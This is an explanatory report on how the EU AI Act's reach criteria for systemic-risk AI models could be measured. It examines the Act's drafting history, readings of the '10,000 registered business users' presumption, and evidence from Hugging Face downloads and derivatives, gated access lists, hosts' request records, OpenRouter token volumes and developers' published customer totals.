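# Can user reach be measured for open-weight and API-distributed AI models?

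## What the EU AI Act asks regulators to count

A general-purpose AI model can handle many different tasks, such as writing, translating or coding, and other companies can build it into their own products. The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules for these models have applied since 2 August 2025. For most of these models, developers have fairly light duties, mainly to do with documentation and copyright. Developers of a smaller group, which the Act calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks they pose to society at large, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

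A model usually enters that group because of the amount of computation used to train it. But the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, can also decide to add a model, and must then consider its reach, meaning how many businesses and people use it. If a developer runs a chatbot on its own website, it can look up the chatbot's approximate reach. For a model that anyone can download, or that people use only through someone else's app, no single company has the number, and the Act doesn't specify whose records the Commission should use.

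### Who can see which users

A model is stored as a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine its output for a given input. Some developers keep the file to themselves and take customers' requests through an API (application programming interface), a connection that lets one piece of software call another. Others publish the file, which makes the model open-weight. According to NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, a developer that publishes the file can no longer withdraw access, moderate use or see what end users do. Taking the file off a download site doesn't help much, since people who already have it can pass it on. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls.

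Up to two more companies may be involved in getting a model from its developer to its users. A host runs the model on its own computers and sells access through an API. The host can be the developer itself or a cloud company that serves many other developers' open-weight models. An app operator then builds the model into a product or an internal tool.

Suppose a company in Lyon sells a translation app. Four hundred hotels pay for it and 3 million of their guests use it. If the company calls the developer's own API, the developer's records show one business account and a volume of text, and don't reveal whether 3 million guests stand behind that account or thirty. If the company rents an open-weight model from a separate host, the account sits in the host's records and the developer sees nothing, unless a contract obliges the host to report. And if the company downloads the weights and runs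 them on its own machines, it may be the only party that knows the model is in use there at all. (In all three cases, guests who merely read a translated menu appear in nobody's records.)

The developer can therefore count one business user or none for the same app and the same people, depending on how the app accesses the model. This gap is worse for some models than for others. NTIA notes that large and heavily used models are more likely than small ones to run in commercial data centres, so some host probably has a record of use for the biggest open-weight models, while there may be no record anywhere for a model that fits on a laptop.

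### Where reach sits in the law

Article 51 of the Act sets out two ways a model can be classified as posing systemic risk. The first is to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and the developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks. The second is for the Commission to decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact. Annex XIII lists the criteria the Commission must consider.

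The list in the EU AI Act has seven points. Five concern the model's parameters, data, training computation, types of input and output, and results on capability tests. The last two concern users. Point (f) is whether the model has a high impact on the EU's internal market because of its reach, which is presumed when it "has been made available to at least 10 000 registered business ..." in the EU. Point (g) is the number of registered end users, with no threshold given.

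A model that triggers the presumption in point (f) meets one of the seven criteria in Annex XIII, but the Commission still has to decide whether to designate it as a model with systemic risk. Triggering the presumption doesn't oblige the developer to notify anyone, because the two-week notification duty applies only to the capabilities route. No developer currently has a standing duty to count its users for the purposes of Annex XIII.

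The annex doesn't rank its criteria, so it's unclear how much weight meeting the reach criterion should carry. Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, points to a study of Russian disinformation that the Commission published under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In that study, the more dangerous the content, the smaller the audience needed for the risk to be systemic. Kutterer doubts that the method can be applied directly to AI models, because their outputs, unlike posts on a platform, aren't open to the public, but takes it as a hint of how the Commission may reason. If the Commission does reason this way, it couldn't decide whether a model poses systemic risk from the number of users alone.

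It is also unclear whether reach could ever be enough without frontier capabilities. Recital 111, in the preamble to the EU AI Act, says that a model should count as systemic if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". The "or" suggests that a mediocre model in very wide use would qualify. But the Act defines systemic risk to cover only risks specific to high-impact capabilities, which suggests that it would not. Kutterer asked early on whether the known risks of smaller models fall outside this definition even when those risks become systemic. If the Commission designated a model for reach alone, neither it nor the developer would seem to have a decisive argument. The developer could cite the definition, and the Commission could cite the recital and Article 51, which gives equivalent impact as an alternative to equivalent capabilities.

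### How reach ended up in an annex

The drafts help explain the odd fit between the recital and the articles. In autumn 2023 Spain held the Presidency of the Council, which represents member-state governments, and was negotiating the final text with the European Parliament. Its plan of 17 October, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), had a separate tier for general-purpose AI systems "at scale". A system would fall into this tier at [10 000] registered business users or [45 million] registered end users (the square brackets are in the original). The company would then have to run a risk-management process and let vetted outsiders try to make the system misbehave. It could ask for an exemption by showing that its system didn't pose the risks that come with wide adoption.

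The October note called calculating the number of users "straight-forward" for systems behind an API. For systems that users obtain through a "library", it said a method still "needs to be developed" and left this to later implementing acts. Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) objected that it was unclear how a model's users "may be counted at all". The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023) called the plan's reliance on specific metrics impracticable.

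The same note also proposed measuring a model's impact by the number of high-risk applications companies had built on it, which might have worked better for open weights. Anyone registering a high-risk AI system with the EU would have had to name the underlying model. The resulting register would have covered downloaded models as well as those accessed through an API, though only for high-risk uses. Annex XIII does not include this criterion.

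The talks nearly broke down in November. Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act update* (2023) recounts that three member states issued a joint paper against binding rules for foundation models. The Commission circulated a compromise on 19 November, and the Council of the EU followed with a second Presidency note on 28 November, the draft that gave reach the most weight. It applied the test to models instead of systems and dropped the figure for end users, but a model with 10,000 registered business users in the EU was now automatically presumed to have significant market impact. Either that impact or meeting a compute threshold of 10^26 operations was enough for systemic-risk status. A developer who met either test had two weeks to notify the Commission and could try to rebut the classification. The draft's annex for guiding the Commission's discretionary decisions mentioned only size, cost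 and benchmarks, not reach.

Ten days later the positions had swapped. Negotiators reached political agreement on 8 December. Kutterer, working from a compromise text dated the day before, found that it listed the 10,000 figure among the factors the Commission may consider and set no number for end users. *Here's how the EU will regulate AI tools like OpenAI's ChatGPT* (Deutsch, 2023) reported the same arrangement from a document Bloomberg had seen, in which compute would trigger the extra duties automatically and user numbers could support a designation. The compute threshold had dropped to 10^25.

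The November wording on business users went into the annex almost unchanged, but it now served a different function. Under the November draft, every developer would have needed to know how many business users it had, because the two-week period began when it reached 10,000. The move to the annex removed that need and much of the pressure to work out the counting method, which the October note had left for later.

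### The figures from the Digital Markets Act

Both 2023 figures match the Digital Markets Act, a 2022 law on the largest online platforms. According to the Council of the EU's *Digital Markets Act* page, a "gatekeeper" platform must have at least 45 million monthly end users and at least 10,000 business users in the EU, and must also meet a threshold for turnover or market value. The October note doesn't give a source for its numbers, but it seems fairly safe to infer that they came from this law. The Digital Services Act also uses 45 million, but it has no figure for business users. Kutterer adds that the December agreement drew on elements of both laws and that its rebuttal procedure resembles the one for gatekeepers.

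The EU AI Act took its user numbers from the Digital Markets Act without the definitions needed to count them. The Digital Markets Act's annex, reproduced on EUR-Lex, counts active users. End users are active if they used the service at least once in the month, and business users if they used it at least once in the year. Each user counts once per service, regardless of how often they use it. For end users, the platform must start from logged-in data, where double counting is least likely, and add another measure, such as IP addresses or cookies, if people can also use the service without logging in. Each distinct business account counts as one business user. The platform must explain its method and the risk of over- or undercounting, and where it can't measure precisely, it must give the best approximation available.

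The annex then defines activity separately for ten kinds of service, which don't include AI models. The two closest are cloud computing and operating systems, and their definitions of business users differ. For cloud computing, business users are companies that provided cloud services from the platform's infrastructure during the year, and the platform can list them. For operating systems, they are developers who published, updated or offered at least one program that runs on the system in any way, even if the system's maker doesn't know about them. An open-weight model looks more like an operating system. If it were treated like one, the company in Lyon would count as a business user however it got the weights, and somebody would have to estimate how many such companies there are.

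### Two readings of "10,000 registered business users"

The AI Act's count in point (f) covers "registered" business users to whom a model "has been made available". The Act doesn't define a registered business user, but it defines making a model available on the market as supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that placing on the market, the first such supply, can happen through APIs, downloads, cloud services or integration into applications. For an open-weight model, "made available" suggests a broad count of business users, while "registered" suggests a narrow one.

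What might be called the availability reading depends on the words "made available". A file on a public download site is available to every business in the EU, so under this reading any commercially released open-weight model meets the presumption on its first day, even if nobody ever downloads it. This is hard to accept, because the figure of 10,000 and the word "registered" would have no effect for such models.

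On the register reading, a business counts only if somebody has signed it up. Open weights on a site without a login then have no registered users, however many companies run them. This reading fits the drafting history better. If availability were enough, the special method for libraries that the October note called for would have been unnecessary, because everyone would always have counted. The same note explained registered business users as "i.e. developers", which suggests that the drafters were thinking of companies that hold an API account and build on the model.

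Under the register reading, it is still unclear whose register counts. If only the developer's own accounts count, a popular open-weight model served by dozens of hosts could have a count of zero. If hosts' accounts count too, someone has to combine customer lists from competing companies and remove the duplicates. It is also unclear whether to count the hotels, which have accounts with the company in Lyon but none with a developer or host, so the app could count as one business user or 401.

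Even then, "made available" is hard to apply to hosts that offer many models. If a host has 12,000 business customers in the EU and lets each of them call any of its 200 models, it has arguably made all 200 available to 12,000 registered business users, including models that get only a handful of requests a month. The Digital Markets Act avoids this problem by counting only active users. The AI Act has no activity requirement, so a literal count would also include accounts that have been dormant for years.

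Point (g) has a simpler version of the same gap, because it refers to registered end users without saying who they are registered with. The 3 million hotel guests may have accounts with the app or no accounts at all.

### The position in December 2026

The Commission can specify and update the criteria in Annex XIII by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and could settle most of these questions that way. It doesn't seem to have done so. The closest thing to a definition is in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. It proposes counting the people who interact directly with a model, but carries a notice that it doesn't necessarily reflect the Commission's position.

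Parliament and Council have since amended the AI Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026. The European Commission's list of the changes it proposed covered deadlines for high-risk systems, relief for smaller companies and the powers of its AI Office, but included nothing on how models come to be classed as systemic. Legislators can add to a proposal, so the consolidated Act is the source for the exact current wording of points (f) and (g).

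The Commission also does not seem to have publicly designated any model because of its reach, so neither reading of point (f) has been tested in a legal dispute with a developer.

The Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook from July 2025 that developers can use to show compliance, includes the numbers of business users and end users among the possible sources of systemic risk that a developer should consider. But these appear in the safety and security chapter, which sets out duties for models that already have systemic-risk status, so a developer considers user numbers under the Code only after the classification that Annex XIII is meant to inform.

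## What download and derivative counts show

For open-weight models, download counts are the easiest evidence to look up. Most published figures come from Hugging Face, whose website, the Hub, is the main place where developers share model weights. The Hub shows a public download count for each model, but this count is not a reliable estimate of the number of users.

Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model. The company in Lyon might download a model once and serve all its hotel guests from its own machines, and the Hub would record one download. A programmer whose test software fetches the same model after every code change could add several hundred downloads in a week without having any users.

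### How Hugging Face records a download

Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the Hub measures downloads by counting requests for certain "query files" in a model's folder, called a repository. Counting every file would make large models look more popular than they are, because their weights may fill dozens of files. The default query file is a short configuration file that describes the model's structure, though some software libraries set a different one. The Hub does count every file in GGUF, a format popular for running compressed models on personal computers, so someone who copies a repository holding ten compressed versions adds ten downloads.

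Any request for a query file counts as a download, even one that only asks for information about the file and transfers nothing. Software can send such a request to check whether its saved copy is still current, so a counted download may involve no weights. The rule also misses downloads in which a program fetches the weights without requesting the query file, according to an answer in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?* Hugging Face is stricter with datasets, counting everything that one IP address fetches from a dataset within five minutes as a single download, according to *Datasets Download Stats*.

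In an old forum thread, *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?*, a user named jodiak asked why a private, unused model had 11 downloads. Someone replied that Hugging Face's own hosted API raised the counter whenever it loaded a model. Another user, llama-anon, asked whether the counter was broken after one model showed 758 million downloads in a month.

In *Why do we call "download counts" a noisy variable?*, Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face adds more sources of error, including VPNs, virtual machines that change their internet address, and spam that the company may remove long afterwards. Jernite advises researchers to allow for this noise in their results. Rankings can also be unreliable because the query file depends on a model's format and library, so two models with the same number of users can have quite different counts.

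### Removing the automated downloads

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful attempt to clean up download counts. Several of the researchers work at Hugging Face, and they used its internal download history from June 2020 to August 2025. Their dataset covers 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads, though the paper's introduction gives 1.7 billion downloads.

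The counts include at most one download per user per day, which removes most of the effect of a test that runs every ten minutes. They still don't measure the number of users, because someone whose software fetches a model every day for a year counts 365 times, while the company in Lyon still counts once.

They also dropped every model with fewer than 200 total downloads, since hardly anyone besides the developer is likely to use those. This removed more than half of the 1.88 million models then on the Hub but only 2.4% of downloads, so it makes little difference to estimates of total use.

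In the most important correction, Longpre and colleagues counted only downloads within a year of a model's creation for their main rankings. Even after the other corrections, models from before 2023 had a disproportionate share of downloads, because outdated software keeps fetching them automatically. They give the example of OPT-125M, a tiny language model. vLLM, a widely used program for running models, downloads it for its automated tests, although hardly anyone uses the model for anything else.

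This filter is sensible for tracking trends, since a better or cheaper model usually appears within a year. It suits a regulator less well because a business that built a product on a model two years ago may still be running it, and Annex XIII has no rule that users stop counting when a model gets old. The filter also can't exclude automated tests on new models, which may be common when a developer releases a small model with an unusual design.

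Longpre and colleagues argue that downloads, cleaned up in this way, are by far the most reliable measure of open-model use. They are comparing downloads with the alternatives, most of which are poor, so their claim is compatible with the view of Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, who rejected public proxies of this kind as a measure of reach. A cleaned count can show fairly well which new models are attracting developers' interest, but no filtering can recover how many businesses or people are behind each download.

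### Small models get most of the downloads

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) covers a narrower set of about 1,500 prominent language models released since ChatGPT. It leaves out image generators and the small models that software uses for search and classification. By March 2026 the Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, the American ones 723 million and the European ones 163 million. A year earlier the Chinese models had 97 million and the American ones 177 million.

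For this comparison, Lambert and Brand used monthly figures from Hugging Face up to 10 July 2025 and removed unusual spikes. For later months, they added downloads from their own daily records without removing spikes. At the end of July 2025, China led by only 23 million downloads, so nearly all of its eventual 428 million lead built up in the unfiltered period. The lead is probably real, because both countries' models were treated the same way and it would take a lot of spikes to produce a gap that large, but its size is less certain.

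Alibaba's Qwen models account for 942 million of the Chinese downloads, leaving about 208 million for all other Chinese developers, including DeepSeek. Much of Qwen's advantage comes from very small models. In February 2026, six Qwen models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters had about as many downloads as all the models from six competing developers, including OpenAI and Nvidia. Across the whole set, models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accounted for about 75% of downloads.

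Downloads tilt further toward small models when the count covers every kind of model on the Hub. 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), a Chinese financial news site, reported the figures from Hugging Face's Summer 2026 review in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. Among models of known size, those with fewer than 1 billion parameters had 83% of all downloads to date, while those with more than 100 billion had 1%.

The small models that dominate downloads are very unlikely to reach the Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 training operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, the unit of text a model reads, so a model with 10 billion parameters would have to train on roughly 170 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. The open models that do reach it are mostly in the 1%. These models usually run in data centres, so a single download is more likely to come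 from a host or a large company with many users. Download counts therefore probably understate reach most for the models that the Commission has most reason to examine.

Lambert and Brand's Relative Adoption Metric partly corrects for size by comparing a model's downloads with a baseline for its size class. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had 17 to 20 times their baseline downloads, while DeepSeek V3.2 was well below its baseline. The metric allows a fairer comparison between large and small models, but a ratio can't show whether a model has reached a threshold of 10,000 business users.

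They acknowledge many of the same limits. Other sites, such as ModelScope, also distribute models. A large deployment can count as one download, and cloud companies may reuse a saved copy instead of downloading the model again. Automated tests and bots inflate the counts, mostly for small models. They still conclude that all the available usage data correlate strongly with downloads. That seems right for countries but less so for individual developers, since Qwen leads by far in downloads while DeepSeek leads on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to hosts.

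### Totals that change afterwards

An all-time download total should never fall, but in June 2026 a developer who was recording these totals daily on Hugging Face found that several had. In five days, the total for Qwen3.5-4B fell from 19.7 million to 18.0 million, a drop of 8.6%. A larger Qwen model's total fell by 3.6% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 10.4%. Hugging Face replied in the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* that this was a known issue the team was working on, but gave no cause.

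The published figures on how many models people use don't fit together either. In data from Longpre and colleagues, 851,000 models had at least 200 downloads by August 2025. A year later, according to Wallstreetcn, Hugging Face reported that 85.6% of its 2.96 million models had fewer than 200, which leaves about 426,000 with at least 200. The number of models that have ever reached 200 downloads shouldn't halve in a year unless Hugging Face revised its past download counts, a great many models disappeared, or the two counts measure different things. The last explanation seems most likely, but Longpre and colleagues used the stricter method, so one would expect their number to be the smaller of the two, not the larger.

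Figures on concentration need similar care. Hugging Face's *State of Open Source on Hugging Face: Spring 2026* attributes 49.6% of all downloads to the 200 most popular models. Longpre and colleagues give the same percentage for 2,875 models, counting every model that ranked in the top 200 in any week over five years. The Spring report probably oversimplified that description, so its figure of 200 models is likely too low by a factor of about 14. Downloads are certainly concentrated, since 1.5% of repositories had 99.2% of them by the Summer review.

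Revisions of 5 or 10% wouldn't matter much to a regulator if downloads tracked users closely. The bigger problem is that a real change in downloads can reflect either less use or more. If a model's monthly downloads fell by a third, Hugging Face might have changed its counting, companies might have stopped using the model, or they might have switched from running it on their own machines to using a hosting provider. In the last case, the model's reach could be growing while its downloads fall. After months of collecting such data for a public dashboard, Lambert still called all measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise" in *How big is the open model economy today?* (November 2026).

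### Who gets the credit for a derivative

Many people download only a derivative of a model, a version that someone else has fine-tuned (trained further for a particular purpose), compressed or converted to another format. Downloads of a derivative can count towards either its maker or the developer of the base model. Longpre and colleagues consider both methods valid and use each for different analyses.

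The rankings depend heavily on whether downloads of a copied model count towards the account that published the copy or the original developer. Among models created in the year to August 2025, lmstudio-community had the largest share of downloads, at 16.4%, followed by DeepSeek at 9.6% and Qwen at 4.6%. The lmstudio-community account mainly publishes compressed copies of other developers' models for LM Studio, a program for running them on a personal computer. It would lose most of its share if those downloads counted towards the original developers.

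The same project has produced two very different figures for China's share of downloads. In the paper's table for that year, Chinese developers have 17.1% and unaffiliated individuals 33.8%. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* uses a table from the project in which China has 44.2%, or 2.7 billion downloads, and individuals 13.9%. Since 2.7 billion is more than the paper's total for all countries over five years, the second table must use a different count, perhaps the less precise public data behind the project's online dashboard. Part of the gap may also come from crediting derivatives to their base models, which would move downloads from individuals to China.

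The number of derivatives shows how often developers choose a model to build on. By Lambert and Brand's count, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Constellation Research, quoting Hugging Face's Summer review, reports 151,448 derivatives for Qwen and 82,506 for Google. The Qwen figure had passed 170,000 by the Fall review, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng) in *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026).

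Derivative counts depend on uploaders labeling each model with its base model. Without that label, a derivative isn't linked to its base model. If the label names an intermediate copy, the derivative is counted under that copy instead of the original. This is why Unsloth, an account that publishes compressed and ready-to-train versions of other developers' models, is the third-largest source of derivatives, although many of its versions are based on Qwen models. Lambert and Brand exclude converted copies and require more than five downloads, but a burst of spam in June 2024 still got into their counts. Most derivatives probably have very few users, because many models on the Hub never reach 200 downloads.

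Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose AI model becomes the provider of a new model if, as a rough test, the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. "Provider" is the EU AI Act's term for a developer with legal duties. Compressing or converting a model uses almost no computation, and ordinary fine-tuning uses far less than a third. Alibaba would therefore remain the only provider for nearly all of the 170,000 Qwen derivatives.

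This is a fairly good argument for crediting users to the base model. If they were credited to the makers of derivatives instead, a model could reach millions of people through thousands of small variants, and none of those people would count towards the one company with duties under the Act. But the rule assigns duties and wasn't written for counting users. Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards or narrow it to a single harmless task, so the users of a derivative don't always face the same risks as users of the original. Some derivatives also merge two base models, and crediting both would count the same users twice. That does no harm when the Commission assesses each model separately, but it would inflate any total across models.

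### From repositories to applications

An application that contains the model is a closer sign of use. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse*, looked for such applications among Spaces, the demos and small web apps on Hugging Face. They collected records of 2.56 million models and 1.06 million Spaces as of 3 February 2026, and linked a model to a Space whenever the Space listed that model in its public description, which gave 667,817 links. As a stricter test, they marked the links where the Space and the model had different owners, which excludes developers demonstrating their own models.

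Only a small share of models appeared in any Space, and a few models had most of the links. Models with more downloads and likes were more likely to appear. Models with many derivatives were not necessarily the ones people put into apps, so a derivative count can't replace a count of applications. Models whose pages clearly stated their task, software library and licence also tended to do better. This suggests that good documentation affects uptake, though popular models may attract more careful documentation.

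Wang and colleagues state that a Space is not the same as a commercial deployment. The Lyon company's paid app would not appear among Spaces, and a link between a model and a Space doesn't show how many visitors the Space has. They also cite Jiang and colleagues (2024) and Palombo and colleagues (2025), who trace models in the code of open-source software. That method can find a model inside a real product if the product's code is public, but most businesses keep their code private.

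### Could gated downloads serve as a register?

Some developers gate their models on Hugging Face, which means a person has to log in and share their username and email address with the developer before downloading the weights. The developer can also ask for other details. Meta has asked people who want its Llama models for their country and affiliation. For an open-weight model, a list of these access requests is the closest equivalent to the "registered business users" in Annex XIII, and it would let the developer identify requests from the EU.

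The list would need a lot of work first. Each entry is a person, so five engineers at one company make five entries, and a student may name a university or no organization at all. The answers may also be unchecked. An entry shows that someone obtained access, but that person may never have run the model. Hugging Face's paid plans give publishers more data. *Publisher Analytics* shows downloads by repository, and the most expensive plan adds a log of individual requests. A developer could use the log to remove automated traffic and see which accounts came back, but neither record covers what happens to the weights after they leave the Hub.

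Most of the users missing from a gated model's access list get the model through someone who is on it. A hosting company needs to gain access only once to serve thousands of business customers, who never appear on the developer's list. Anyone with access can also publish a converted copy without a gate, even if the licence forbids it. Gating is optional, so many popular models have no list at all.

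A gate could still provide a minimum count of business users. If a developer's list contained 10,000 different EU companies after removing duplicates, the Commission would have a reasonable case that the model met the presumption in point (f), if it treated access as enough. A list of 300 companies would not show whether the model met the presumption, because one of the 300 might be a host with 12,000 customers.

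## What hosts' records, API volume and surveys show

A host has far more information about a model's use than a download site does, because every request passes through the host's computers and nearly all come from an account. Röttger and colleagues propose that regulators collect hosts' records of these requests. Their study for the Joint Research Centre explains how to turn the records into a monthly count for each model.

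Röttger and colleagues define reach to include anyone who gives a model an input and gets a response, such as someone who types a question into a chatbot or a developer who sends requests through an API. In the Lyon example, guests who type a sentence into the translation app count, but those who only read a translated menu don't. The definition also excludes people who read an AI-written article or whose email goes through an AI spam filter, because counting such indirect exposure would put almost every internet user within reach of the major models.

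The definition makes counting possible, but it fits poorly with their main worry, that a widely used model with a political or cultural bias could gradually shift what a society believes. If a journalist uses such a model to write a slanted article and a million people read it, only the journalist is counted as a user.

They also exclude people who run a model on their own machine only for personal use, but still include companies that run one privately for their staff. They expect personal use to be too small to matter when totals are in the millions, and think it impractical to make individuals report it. They are almost certainly right about the amount of use for the largest models, which few people can run at home. For models that fit on a laptop, this is an assumption, since nobody has the figures.

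Röttger and colleagues reject the cheaper alternatives of downloads, GitHub stars, search volume and public surveys. The first three can't show when a model's user count passes a threshold or drops back below it, can't isolate users in the EU, and in some cases are easy to manipulate. Surveys are unsuitable because the Act classifies models, and while people may know that they use ChatGPT, few know which model or version is answering them. The authority would also have to repeat a large survey perhaps every month, because models gain and lose users quickly.

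### A monthly count from whoever serves the model

Under the scheme, the company that gives users access to a model must report. That company could be the developer, a host or an app operator, and the model could be open or closed.

Each company first counts everyone who made more than N requests in a month to any general-purpose model it offers. If the count is below the reporting threshold, the company has nothing more to do. If it is above, the company reports up to three numbers for each model, counting only those with more than N requests: registered users of its apps or websites, IP addresses of people who used them without logging in, and API users. Röttger and colleagues don't fix N. They want it above one, to leave out people who try a model once, but low enough to include casual users. They count API users instead of API keys because one customer can create many keys, and a key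 isn't tied to a particular model.

The authority then adds up each model's numbers across all companies and compares the total with the trigger threshold. If the total is above the threshold, the model's reach would count towards systemic-risk status. The study suggests a reporting threshold in the thousands of users, which it predicts would bring in hundreds of companies, and a trigger threshold in the millions. Nobody has the data to set either figure properly, so companies would report for several months before the authority fixed the thresholds and any new duties began. The study leaves open whether the AI Act permits such a reporting duty.

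The total mixes people, IP addresses and API accounts. The API figure may be more useful by itself, because many API accounts belong to businesses. That makes it fairly close to the number of "registered business users" in point (f), where the presumption starts at 10,000. In a total of several million, 10,000 businesses would be hard to notice, but the authority could easily keep the API column separate.

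Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme would count some people twice but call the likely effect negligible. They are clearly right about an app operator's API account, which adds only one to the count of the app's own users. They are less clearly right about people who use the same model through several companies. The companies report totals without names, so the authority couldn't remove the duplicates. If people typically used a popular open-weight model through three apps, 1 million people would be counted as 3 million.

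### A thousand small apps

Undercounting could be a much bigger problem. Suppose 1,000 apps in the EU run on the same open-weight model, which they all rent from one large host. Each app has 3,000 users a month, below the reporting threshold of 5,000, and nobody uses more than one of the apps.

Every app is below the threshold, so none reports anything. The host's other customers put it above the threshold, and it reports 1,000 API users for this model. The authority therefore records 1,000 users for a model that 3 million people use. If the apps ran the model on their own machines, the authority would record zero.

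Röttger and colleagues would probably reply that this case is unrealistic, because they expect a few large services to have most of the users and many small services to have few each. They also suggest adjusting the reporting threshold over time, for example until the reports cover 90% of all users.

That answer works for AI use as a whole, but reports that cover 90% of all users might not cover 90% of each model's users. A few big chatbots could account for most of the 90%, while the reports missed nearly everyone using a model popular with small businesses. Lowering the threshold to 2,500 would include the hypothetical apps, but it would add 1,000 reporting companies for a single model, when the study's estimate is hundreds in total. The host could instead ask its API customers for rough user numbers and report the sum, but this wouldn't help with apps that run the model themselves.

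The scheme also doesn't address fine-tuned versions. If the threshold were low enough to include the 1,000 apps, but each had fine-tuned the model slightly, their operators might report 1,000 different models with 3,000 users each. Under the Commission's guidelines, nearly all of these would still be the original developer's model, so it would make sense to add up their users. But the authority would need a rule for doing so, and operators would need to know which base model they were using.

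Closed models raise a similar question. The study gives a dated version of GPT-4o, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, as an example of a model. If the authority counted every dated version separately, a developer that updated its model often could have many millions of users without any one version reaching the trigger threshold.

### What OpenRouter's figures add

Hosts also record how many tokens each customer's requests use, usually because they charge by the token. Most keep these figures private. The main public source is OpenRouter, which routes requests to hundreds of models.

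Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens from OpenRouter, where several of them work, without access to the text. Open-weight models' share of tokens grew to about a third by late 2025. In the year to November 2025, DeepSeek's open models processed 14.4 trillion tokens, Qwen's 5.6 trillion and Meta's 4.0 trillion.

Lambert and Brand used OpenRouter's monthly lists of the ten most-used open models. The Chinese share of tokens in these lists rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. Meta's share peaked at 37.4% in January 2025, fell to zero by August and was still zero in January 2026. A share of zero means only that no Meta model made the top ten.

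Meta ranks much higher by downloads than on OpenRouter. Its Llama models had 476 million cumulative downloads by March 2026, second only to Qwen. Many of these were old, but about 152 million came after September 2025, when the total was 324 million. Llama was missing from OpenRouter's top ten during roughly the same period.

Automated downloads could explain part of the gap, and people running Llama on their own machines may explain another part. Aubakirova and colleagues point out that small models are the ones people most often host themselves, and that no API service can record this use. Businesses may also get Llama from other hosts. Longpre and colleagues looked at OpenRouter's data and decided against using it, partly because its users and models are limited, and partly because it favours models that have no API elsewhere. Llama is available from many hosts, so its users have less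 reason to go through OpenRouter. Meta's absence probably does show that developers who readily switch between models lost interest in Llama, but it is weak evidence of how many businesses or people still use it.

A model can also have high API volume without a comparable number of downloads, as Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash did. Xiaomi released it in December 2025, and by January it had 27.2% of the tokens in OpenRouter's top ten. A regulator tracking only Hugging Face downloads could have missed it.

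### Why tokens are not users

Unlike a download count, a token count shows that a model was run, but it doesn't show how many people used it. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) warns that token volume is not a count of users or requests, and that the rankings cover only OpenRouter's own traffic.

The amount of text per request varies widely. According to Aubakirova and colleagues, the average request grew about fourfold in under two years, to more than 6,000 tokens, mainly because programmers were sending more code. Programming requests often had over 20,000 tokens of input. If a hotel guest used 500 tokens to translate a short menu, 3,000 guests would use 1.5 million tokens, and one programmer could use as many in 75 requests.

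Software agents weaken the link further, because they carry out long tasks by calling a model repeatedly and can send those 75 requests while the programmer is away. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reports that the average organisation's use of reasoning tokens, which models generate while working through a problem, rose 320-fold in a year on its API. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), agentic work through Codex, its coding tool, makes up 99.8% of weekly output tokens "across OpenAI", which apparently refers to the company's own staff. If other companies come to use agents this heavily, token volume will mostly measure how much work businesses give to agents.

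In September 2026, Tencent's Hy4 preview topped OpenRouter's rankings with 19.7 trillion tokens. The rankings cover thirty days at most, so this one model processed more tokens on OpenRouter in a month than all of DeepSeek's open models did in the year to November 2025. It seems very unlikely that the number of people using these models grew nearly as fast.

Users' locations are also hard to measure. Aubakirova and colleagues assigned each account to a region by its billing address, so an American company with a million users in Spain would count as American. A host could still use token volume to decide which API customers to ask about their user numbers, since an account with heavy traffic is more likely to belong to a large app.

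### What closed developers publish

Closed-model developers have the best records, but they publish mostly company-wide totals. Friar (2026), in *The Work Now Within Reach*, reports more than one billion weekly users and 2.5 million businesses for OpenAI, with no breakdown by model or country. In an earlier announcement, *1 million businesses putting AI to work*, OpenAI defined business customers as organisations that pay for its workplace version of ChatGPT or for its API. Under that definition, a law firm with ten ChatGPT accounts and an API customer whose app has 3 million users would each count as one business.

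Anthropic has reported more than 300,000 business customers, also as a single worldwide figure. When it announced a $30 billion funding round, it said that over 500 customers were each spending more than $1 million a year. Spending may be better than the number of accounts for identifying customers that run large services, but it has the same weakness as token counts, because a company can spend a lot on agents that serve only its own staff.

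These totals may still be enough for point (f). OpenAI would have 10,000 business customers in the EU if 0.4% of its customers were there, and Anthropic would if 3.3% were. Both companies almost certainly pass that mark across all their models. Their main models probably do too, but a little-used model might not, because customers are spread across many models.

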